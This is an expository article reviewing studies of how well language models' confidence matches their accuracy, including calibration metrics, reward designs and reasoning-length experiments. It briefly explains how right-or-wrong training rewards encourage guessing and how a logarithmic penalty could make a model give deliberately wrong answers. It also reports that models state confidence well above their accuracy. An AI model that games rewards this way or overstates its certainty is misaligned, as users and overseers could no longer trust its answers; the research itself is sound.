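A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. The measure of confidence that takes the least computation averages the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, either over the final answer or over the whole response. This average measures how predictable the text was, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, and the model gave 19 of them a probability of 100% and the other 20%. The ordinary average is 96%, and the geometric mean (the twentieth root of the product) is about 92%, even though the one doubtful token may have made the answer wrong.

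Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true or false, and took the probability they gave to "true" as their confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, published the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, with its actual success rate as the target. Both groups obtained reasonably calibrated confidence, but in later tests, reviewed by Damani, Puri and colleagues in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), stated confidence was usually well above accuracy.

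Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counting how often it reaches the same answer. If 83 of 100 further responses agree with the first, the confidence is 83%. This takes about a hundred times as much computation as answering once. Finally, researchers can train a readout, an extra output that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right.

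### Calibrated and useless

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score depends on both calibration and separation.

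Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% for 60 answers (54 right) and 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C | 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers have the same confidence, so that confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check, and replacing it with another value wouldn't improve the model. Model C is badly overconfident, yet a user who noticed the pattern could accept only answers above 95% and never be wrong. Model C's confidence is also easy to correct by replacing 99% with 100% and 90% with 0%.

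Expected calibration error (ECE) can also be low just because the questions are easy. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of only 0.03 if 97% of its answers are right.

### Arithmetic word problems

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared several of these methods on five small open models. They used more than two thousand word problems from GSM8K (school-level problems), GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with more awkward numbers) and SVAMP (shorter problems). The table gives the ECE for two of the models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

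| | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSM-Hard | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 35.0% | 95.8% | 81.0% |
| ECE, final-answer tokens | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| ECE, all tokens in the response | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| ECE, probability of "true" | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| ECE, dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.028 |

For Qwen, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the final-answer tokens equals the share of wrong answers on both sets, 4.2% and 19%. Its confidence in those tokens must therefore have been close to 100% throughout. A reasoning model has usually worked out the number before it writes its final answer, so it only has to copy that number, which is easy even when the number is wrong.

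Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than averaging over the answer tokens alone for nearly every model and dataset. The average token probability tends to rise during responses that end in a right answer and fall during the others. Each difference is small, but they add up over a long response.

The dropout method switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the answer's probabilities change from run to run. It did best on GSM-Hard, but it needs about five extra runs per question and must be tuned separately for each model and dataset.

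Ma, Schell and colleagues then corrected the confidences with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to examples with known answers. For Llama's answer tokens on GSM-Hard, this cut the ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement. The corrections did not always work on other questions or models. A correction fitted to Llama's results on GSM-Hard raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, and one fitted to a smaller Qwen model's results on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458. As in Kosoy's theory, a good forecast depends on the population of questions.

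### Agreement among repeated answers

Of the methods that need no known answers, asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agree has given the best results on mathematics. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models on GSM8K and on PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems in several languages. With 100 answers to each question, agreement had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.102 for the tokens of the whole response, 0.135 for stated confidence and 0.147 for the answer tokens. Agreement was also much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for stated confidence, averaged over mathematics and three sets of factual and science questions.

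Agreement measures how consistent the model's answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100% confidence. On the factual and science questions, the ECE of agreement rose to 0.144.

Generating a hundred answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues looked for a way to use only two. Two answers to a single question show only whether they agree, so the method averages agreement over many questions with similar confidence. Suppose the model's token probabilities give a confidence of about 95% on each of 100 questions, and the two answers agree on 80 of them. The method then replaces 95% with 80%. After the method has collected enough pairs, the model needs to answer each new question only once. This brought the ECE on mathematics down to 0.045 without using any known correct answers.

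Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, the corrected confidence becomes calibrated to the rate of agreement, but they don't prove this for the rate of correct answers. The correction barely changes how answers rank by confidence, so its AUROC was 0.65, about the same as for the original token probabilities. A more complex version that learns from the model's internal state reached 0.71 when trained with five answers per question.

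### Programs that look right

Confidence is harder to get from token probabilities in programming, because a test checks what the whole program does. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, describe a program that should compare every pair of items in a list but compares only neighbours. One model wrote it with about the same average token probability as a correct solution.

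Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of programming tasks. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short functions, CodeLlama's average token probability was 96.2% for programs that passed the tests and 95.6% for those that failed. On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks make more use of software libraries, it was 94.3% for programs that passed and 95.6% for those that failed. CodeLlama solved 75 of those tasks, but the quarter of its programs with the highest confidence all failed. The researchers also tried 17 measures of uncertainty taken during or after writing, including disagreement among samples and another model's assessment. None reached an AUROC of 0.70 on HumanEval+ or on MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory problems.

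CodeLlama solves 46% of the MBPP+ problems. Recalibrating its raw token confidence with a fitted correction lowered its Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, the same score a forecaster would get by giving every program a 46% chance of passing. On BigCodeBench, the correction lowered the score from 0.856 to 0.061, which also matches a constant forecast at the pass rate.

In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the same researchers studied models that classify code instead of writing it. One task was to decide whether a C function has a security vulnerability, so here the model's confidence does amount to a probability for a sentence. The seven models were right only about 60 to 64% of the time, on a dataset where 54% of the functions are vulnerable. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that recalibration often improved the calibration scores without consistently helping a user choose which predictions to accept.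 This is partly because a correction can change the confidence values without changing their order, in which case a user who accepts the most confident 20% of predictions accepts the same ones as before.

These code models are small and not new, and the results for writing programs rely mostly on token probabilities. Other researchers have trained a model to report its confidence, which distinguished correct code from incorrect code better.

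### Frontier models

Stronger models give more useful confidences on questions with short answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Fifty were calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. One asks for the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded to the nearest whole number. (The digit is 4, so the answer is 85.) Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations.

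On the full set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than about 0.19, the score expected from picking an answer at random and giving it 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident on all four types of question. Newer models can still be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering outside mathematics and code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

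Research mathematics is a much harder test, because nobody has an answer key. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes using calculus. The model had to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and give a probability for each. The researchers removed eight that were already solved and five with faulty wording, leaving 87.

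The model then worked on the problems until 1 September 2026. Its forecasts implied about 54 solutions, and it found 9.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% or the roughly 0.09 from always forecasting 10%. The forecasts were better at ranking the problems than at giving probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.71, though this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on the same argument. The 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more made up a fifth of the total and included four of the nine that were solved.

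Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. Its 90% forecast, for example, depended on inequalities it never managed to prove. But the design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model kept only the problems it rated at 50% or more, and the highest of many imperfect estimates tend to be too high. A list chosen by someone else would be a fairer test. The forecasts also depend on how much work the model would do, which the researchers did not fix in advance. None of the forecasts is a probability that a conjecture is true, since a proof and a counterexample both counted as success.

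### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Usually a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Damani and colleagues point out that this rewards guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence accurately.

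Their remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence gets −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, which makes the average p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

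The kind of penalty matters because a logarithmic one can favor deliberately wrong answers. With that penalty, the average reward for reporting an honest confidence of p would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 65%. On a question that hard, the model would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, since that earns 0.

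Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over three sets of test problems. The last two rows use answers from the model trained with ordinary rewards, but their confidence comes from other sources.

| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
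| Right-or-wrong rewards, stated | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Brier penalty added, stated | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards, simple readout | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards, second model as judge | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

The model trained with ordinary rewards was wrong 27% of the time and had an ECE of 0.26, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% on almost every question. Its AUROC was 0.47, which means its confidence didn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training still improved its ECE on mathematics, because accuracy rose, and worsened it only on other kinds of question, from 0.45 to 0.49.

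Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary rewards and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Over five mathematics sets, the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Whether such training worsens calibration therefore depends on whether the measure counts gains in accuracy.

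Ma, Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the rise in confidence. The average reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses, so keeping alternatives open earns no extra reward. Training can therefore push the probability of one response to 100%. On a slightly different question, the model may be just as certain of a wrong response. A model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward, so Ma, Wen and colleagues overstate their result when they say that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. Their argument does show that ordinary rewards permit the extreme confidence seen in the experiment.

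### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

The Brier penalty may slightly reduce accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration when a single reward covers both. Correct responses tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones, so making them more likely raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. They therefore reward the answer's tokens only for being right and the confidence's tokens only for matching the model's success.

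To make the second reward less erratic, they compare the confidence with a weighted average of the response's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that were right. If five of eight attempts succeed and the two parts have equal weight, the target is about 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong one.

On AIME 2024, ordinary rewards gave an accuracy of 40.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.515 for stated confidence. The Brier penalty gave 32.8% and 0.224, and separate rewards gave 41.6% and 0.188. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these accuracies are rough. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming-contest problems, accuracy was 32.0% with ordinary rewards, 26.7% with the Brier penalty and 31.4% with separate rewards. The ECE fell from 0.393 with ordinary rewards to 0.231 with the Brier penalty and 0.223 with separate rewards. Damani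 and colleagues found that their penalty caused almost no loss of accuracy in mathematics.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, using Qwen3-8B on seven sets of mathematics problems and four of code. The Brier penalty lowered accuracy by about two points on mathematics and three on code. They also found that all stated confidences are limited because models use only a few numbers. On code, the model with separate rewards gave its highest value to about half of its answers, so a user could not use those values to pick out the most reliable quarter.

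Their alternative is a trained readout. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and after each answer they compute

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)),

where P is the model's probability for the next token. The model does not have to write a number, so the confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can also adjust it directly to reduce its squared error, whereas a written number gets only a reward after the fact. Besides this, attempts whose outcome differs most from the confidence count for more when the model learns to answer.

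In one training run on mathematics, the readout gave an accuracy of 75.3%, an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93. Separate rewards for stated confidence averaged 72.2%, 0.217 and 0.85 over three runs. The readout's advantage was smaller on code. Among the most confident 80% of answers, 68.6% of the programs were right with the readout, 67.9% with separate rewards and 65.2% with ordinary rewards. Some of the calibration carried over from code to mathematics. After training only on code, the readout had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 for the best of the stated confidences.

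The readout's target again mixes the result of one attempt with the success rate over eight. Fan and colleagues prove that, when the two are weighted equally, the ideal readout gives 56% of its weight to the chance that this answer is right and 44% to the model's overall success rate on the question. Suppose the model usually gets a question right half the time, but this particular response is 90% likely to be right. The ideal readout is then about 72%. Even a perfectly trained readout would not be the probability that the mathematical sentence is true, because it depends partly on how often the model's other attempts succeed.

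### Poor training or too little computation

The simple readout in Damani and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's overconfidence need not come from computing too little, even though someone who holds the cause claim might expect it to. The readout is a single weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed by the end of its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It still halved the ECE from 0.26 to 0.13 and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.65. The information was already in the model, but training had not taught the model to use it when stating a confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang likewise found that their models' internal states differed between passing and failing programs in ways that the token probabilities did not show.

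Kosoy's calibration argument implies that the models that improved so much after 50 worked examples were making much worse forecasts than the best their computing budgets allow. Their confidences are therefore poor evidence about the number claim.

The causes of the remaining errors are harder to identify. A second model of the same size, trained to judge the answers, reached an AUROC of 0.78. It used more computation than the simple readout because it had to reread each solution, but it also had far more adjustable parameters and its own training. The effects of these advantages cannot be separated in this comparison. To show that computation makes the difference, an experiment would have to keep the trained model fixed and change only how much it computes.

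## Whether a model's uncertainty falls when it computes more

If computational hardness causes an agent's logical uncertainty, more computation should make the agent less unsure of a mathematical fact. Researchers can test this by asking a language model the same question, with the same weights, and varying how long it reasons. Longer reasoning should help less with recall questions, such as what year a small town was founded, because the model lacks a fact rather than a calculation.

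### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can be well calibrated without computing anything. For numbers the size of the one on the plate, always forecasting a 6.3% chance that the number is prime is as well calibrated as running a full primality test.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that the difference appears. Sort the forecasts into groups by their stated probability q. If a group contains a share w of all cases, a share r of that group is true, and the overall share of true cases is r̄, then

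Brier score = Σ w(q − r)² − Σ w(r − r̄)² + r̄(1 − r̄).

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which is large when the forecasts separate true cases from false ones. The last term is the score of someone who always forecasts r̄.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 6.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Tries dividing by 2, 3 and 5 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.048 |
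| Runs a full primality test | 0 | 0.059 | 0 |

So the cause claim predicts that resolution rises with computation. It predicts nothing about calibration error, which a simple correction can often remove.

When a model forecasts whether its own answers are right, r̄ is its accuracy, which can change as the model reasons. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the last term, r̄(1 − r̄), falls from 0.25 to 0.09 even if the model has the same confidence in every answer. A fair comparison therefore sets each Brier score beside the score the model would get by always forecasting its accuracy at that point.

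### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence twice. Each response starts with the model's estimate of its probability of solving the problem, continues with its reasoning and answer, and ends with its estimate of the probability that this answer is right. Training compared the first estimate with the share of 32 attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the second with whether the answer in that response was right. All the training problems were mathematical.

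The table gives average confidence before and after reasoning, for mathematics and for two sets of recall questions, TriviaQA (general quiz questions) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The same weights produce both figures, so any difference between them comes from what the model wrote in between.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Gap, in points |
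|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 78.5% → 83.5% | 62.6% → 54.5% | 15.9 → 29.0 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 64.1% → 81.3% | 51.4% → 54.0% | 12.7 → 27.3 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 42.9% → 46.8% | 37.2% → 33.9% | 5.7 → 12.9 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 93.6% → 86.8% | 91.2% → 64.6% | 2.4 → 22.2 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 89.9% → 79.7% | 88.5% → 52.5% | 1.4 → 27.2 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 87.8% → 53.4% | 87.6% → 44.3% | 0.2 → 9.1 |

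If confidence is calibrated, the gap equals the resolution divided by r̄(1 − r̄). This ratio is the share of the constant forecaster's penalty that the confidence removes. For the smaller model on mathematics, that share would rise from about 16% to 29%. Its measured Brier score after reasoning, 0.130, gives a lower share, 24%, because its confidence is not perfectly calibrated.

The cause claim predicts the wider gap on mathematics. But the gap widened just as much on TriviaQA, where one might expect reasoning to have little effect. One reason is that a model may need to compute to determine what it has stored. Asked whose secretary Della Street was, the smaller model began at 20% confidence, recalled the television series *Perry Mason* while reasoning, and ended at 90%. Asked who was convicted in 2009 of murdering Lana Clarkson, it began at 80%, guessed wrongly after its reasoning turned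 up no name that fitted, and ended at 20%. Recall questions are therefore a poor control, because uncertainty about them can come from both missing data and unfinished computation.

Reasoning can expose a failed calculation in the same way. In one problem, a person with flu infects others, each infected person infects the same number again, and 196 people end up infected. The smaller model set up the equation 1 + x + x² = 196, which has no whole-number solution, and its confidence in its answer of 14 fell from 80% to 30%. (The total should be (1 + x)², so the answer is 13.)

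Two problems make it hard to attribute the change in the table to reasoning. The model gives its closing figure after both reasoning and answering, and Finlay and colleagues did not test a version in which the model answers at once and then states its confidence. The larger model's opening figure is also close to 90% on every set, even SimpleQA, where the model is right 5% of the time. That model evidently never learned to judge a question in advance, so its results exaggerate what reasoning added.

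The same experiment shows that calibration alone can mislead. Finlay and colleagues trained another 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023, almost the same as the 0.022 for the model that also stated its confidence afterwards. But its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.80 for the other model. Its Brier score was 0.143, no better than if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence.

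### Cutting the reasoning short, or drawing it out

Interrupting a model is a more direct way to vary its computation. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut off models' reasoning after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, then made the models immediately answer and state their confidence. They used recall questions, where reasoning hardly affects accuracy, to make changes in confidence easier to see.

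Full reasoning raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, only from 45.7% to 49.1% on NonambigQA, but its Brier score fell from 0.365 to 0.241. Without reasoning, the model's Brier score was much worse than the 0.248 a constant forecast would have scored. Much of the improvement came from reduced overconfidence, since the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.359 to 0.195. The model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.62 to 0.75.

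The kind of reasoning mattered more than the amount. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked, accuracy stayed at about 50% but the Brier score worsened to 0.320. Removing only the model's explicit discussion of its own confidence raised the score to just 0.247. Adding "Wait" at the end to make models continue brought no reliable further gain. Ordinary chat models, which usually reason straight to an answer, showed no steady improvement as they wrote more. But the Brier score of one of them, GLM-4, improved from 0.347 to 0.218 when the prompt included three examples of slower reasoning, with no change to the model's weights.

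Longer reasoning can also make a model more overconfident. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and asked them to name the confidence level, from low to very high, that the reports' scientists had assigned to each. As Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for longer, it chose higher levels, but its accuracy stopped improving beyond a modest reasoning budget. It was right 45.0% of the time at its best budget, compared with 88.3% with web search.

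This looks like missing data, since the published reports print the level beside the statement and a search could find it. The experiment measured how well a model guesses other people's confidence, not how sure the model was of its own guess, so it gives little evidence about whether longer reasoning makes the model's confidence in its own guesses less reliable.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked for the model's confidence in its own answers and report that calibration worsened at some reasoning lengths. Their evidence is weak, because they used 47 trick questions and only 42% of the responses were usable. The expected calibration error (ECE) they report for Llama-3.1-8B is also smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, which is mathematically impossible. That gap actually shrank from 49 points with no reasoning to about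 25 with the most.

The proposed mechanism is still worth taking seriously. A model chooses each word based on what it has already written, so an early wrong guess can shape everything that follows. The text then becomes more consistent and the model becomes more confident, but the answer is no more likely to be right.

Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote over 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote will be wrong about 98% of the time, and the extra computation only makes the result more consistently wrong.

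However, a model that grows more confident in a wrong answer is not always at fault, as the earlier example of dividing the number on the number plate showed. Only an average over many questions can show whether longer reasoning misleads a model.

### Data that follow a known rule

When a fixed rule generates the data, an experimenter knows exactly which facts determine the answer and how to calculate it. An elementary cellular automaton, for example, is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 different rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They tried networks with 1 to 9 layers and widths from 16 to 512.

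Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the pattern has just moved 48 places. The networks learned this almost immediately. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation. Under rule 30, networks of every size predicted the final row no better than chance, even though the starting row determines every cell in it.

When Rule 30 ran for only four steps, a three-layer network of this kind learned to predict the final row of 32 cells exactly. Finzi and colleagues then hid some of the starting cells from it, which separates missing data from missing computation. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows, and the network's average surprise at the final row settled at h bits, which no amount of computation could remove. But the training needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as if the network had to learn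 to try every possible starting row and discard those that did not fit.

The direction of prediction also mattered. When two rows were eight steps of rule 30 apart, networks could predict the later row from the earlier one as well as the information allowed, but they did not reach that limit when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

Finzi and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting rule 54. One network predicted the final row directly, and another wrote out the rows in between, much as a reasoning model writes out its steps. With little compute, the first network did better. Above a threshold, the second suddenly overtook it, probably because it could now run the rule all the way through. Even with the right method, then, more compute may not improve predictions until there is enough to finish the calculation.

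### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

A linear congruential generator produces each number from the last by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 7 continues 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the second-lowest binary digit repeats every four steps. Each higher digit takes twice as long to repeat.

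*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao Tao et al., 2025) found that transformers exploit these cycles. When m was always 2,048, a one-layer network learned to continue sequences with unfamiliar values of a and c. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and so on, as the sequence had enough numbers to show another cycle. When m was also unfamiliar, networks needed at least three layers.

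The one-layer network remained uncertain long after it had enough data to work out the rest of the sequence. If m is known and is a power of two, and the sequence visits all m values before repeating, three consecutive numbers determine everything that follows. For example, the differences between 7, 6 and 1 are −1 and −5, so a is 5, and then c is 3. An observer who can do this arithmetic is certain of the fourth number. The network was still improving hundreds of numbers later, so most of its uncertainty was logical.

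In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number and reveal only part of it. NumPy, a widely used software library, uses one as its default generator. A version with m = 2¹⁶ that reveals 8 bits at a time has at most 2⁴⁵ possible sequences. Six outputs contain 48 bits, so an observer with unlimited computation could usually identify the sequence after six outputs or a few more. The network needed about 128 outputs to reach 90% accuracy. Larger networks were as accurate after 128 outputs as smaller ones were after 256, so extra computation partly made up for less data.

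| Data | Network | What it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15, 48 steps | 1–9 layers | Everything, early in training |
| Rule 54, 48 steps | 1–9 layers | More as computation increased |
| Rule 30, 48 steps | 1–9 layers | Nothing, at any size tried |
| Rule 30, 4 steps | 3 layers | Everything |
| Linear generator, familiar m = 2,048 | 1 layer | Nearly every number, after enough of the sequence |
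| Linear generator, unfamiliar m up to 2¹⁶ | 3 layers or more | Most numbers, after enough of the sequence |
| Permuted generator, m = 2¹⁶ | 4 layers | Over 90% after about 128 outputs |
| Permuted generator, m = 2²² | 4 layers | Over 90% after about 1,024 outputs |

The number of outputs a network needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of m. If that trend held for NumPy's generator, where m is 2¹²⁸, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. These generators are not the kind used in cryptography.

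### What else changes along with computation

Most of the experiments on automata and generators varied the network's size or training, rather than how long a fixed model could compute. Training uses computation, but it also stores facts and methods in the network. A network that is always given m = 2,048 can store that number, while one given an unfamiliar m has to work it out, which may be why it needs more layers.

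A network that fails to learn is also not necessarily too small. When m was at least 2²⁰, Tao and Barkeshli's networks failed if they trained only on the large generator within a fixed budget. The same design succeeded with the same budget when it started from the weights of a network trained on a smaller generator and its early training included a few examples from that smaller generator. The networks had therefore failed because of how they were trained, not because they had too little computation for each prediction.

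A model's stated confidence may depend on the wording of its reasoning. Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from a model's reasoning on NonambigQA and otherwise kept the content as close to the original as they could. The model became more overconfident, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.195 to 0.262, although its AUROC improved from 0.75 to 0.78.

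### A cleaner experiment

A better test would use one fixed model and questions it could not have memorised. Each question could give a random row of 64 cells and ask whether a particular cell will be 1 after k steps of rule 30. The answer is yes about half the time. Working it out directly takes k² cell updates, or 100 for ten steps and 400 for twenty.

To add missing data without changing the calculation, the experimenter tosses a coin for each question and reverses the correct answer if it lands heads. The model sees the coin in half the questions. The cause claim then predicts these Brier scores:

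| | Too little reasoning to finish | Enough reasoning to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the coin | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin hidden | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two kinds of question look equally uncertain when the model has a short reasoning budget. With a longer budget, the model's probability should stay at 50% only for questions with a hidden coin. Doubling k should roughly quadruple the reasoning the model needs to answer the others, unless it finds a shortcut.

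The experimenter should ask the model for the probability that the cell is 1, not for its confidence in an answer, so that the last term of the Brier score stays fixed. At each compute budget, the experimenter can use a separate set of questions to correct for the model's tendency to be over- or underconfident. This removes most of the calibration error and leaves the resolution, the part that computation should change. A readout trained on the model's internal state would help show whether that state contained information missing from the stated probability.

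Some runs should replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. If the score falls just as much, the written steps did not cause the drop. In other runs, the prompt should explain how to apply the rule, and a program should check every row the model writes. If the model fails with a long budget but succeeds with the same budget once it has the instructions, it lacked a method. If it writes every row correctly and its corrected probability still stays near 50%, unfinished computation cannot explain the uncertainty.

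Testing the claim about numbers requires partial calculations. The model could test seven-digit numbers for primality by trial division, stop after a chosen prime, and give a probability that the number is prime. That probability should be about 24% for numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about 52% for numbers not divisible by any prime below 100. A model that gives 80% in the second case has done the same divisions but forecasts less accurately, so it would have a worse Brier score over a few thousand numbers.

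## How coherent a computationally limited agent's beliefs can be

An agent can answer one question well and still have probabilities that contradict each other. For example, someone who has checked that 7614829 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 may sensibly put the chance that it is prime at 24%, then give a conflicting probability for a closely related sentence. Full coherence requires logical omniscience, so every limited agent is incoherent somewhere, but limited computation explains some of these failures much better than others.

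### Why full coherence is out of reach

Checking even a finite list of probabilities for coherence can be infeasible. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) studied lists of clauses, each of which joins simple statements or their negations with "or" and has a stated probability. They asked whether any probability distribution over the possible combinations of truth values gives every clause its stated probability. For example, no distribution gives A 40%, B 30% and "A or B" 80%, because "A or B" can be at most 70% likely.

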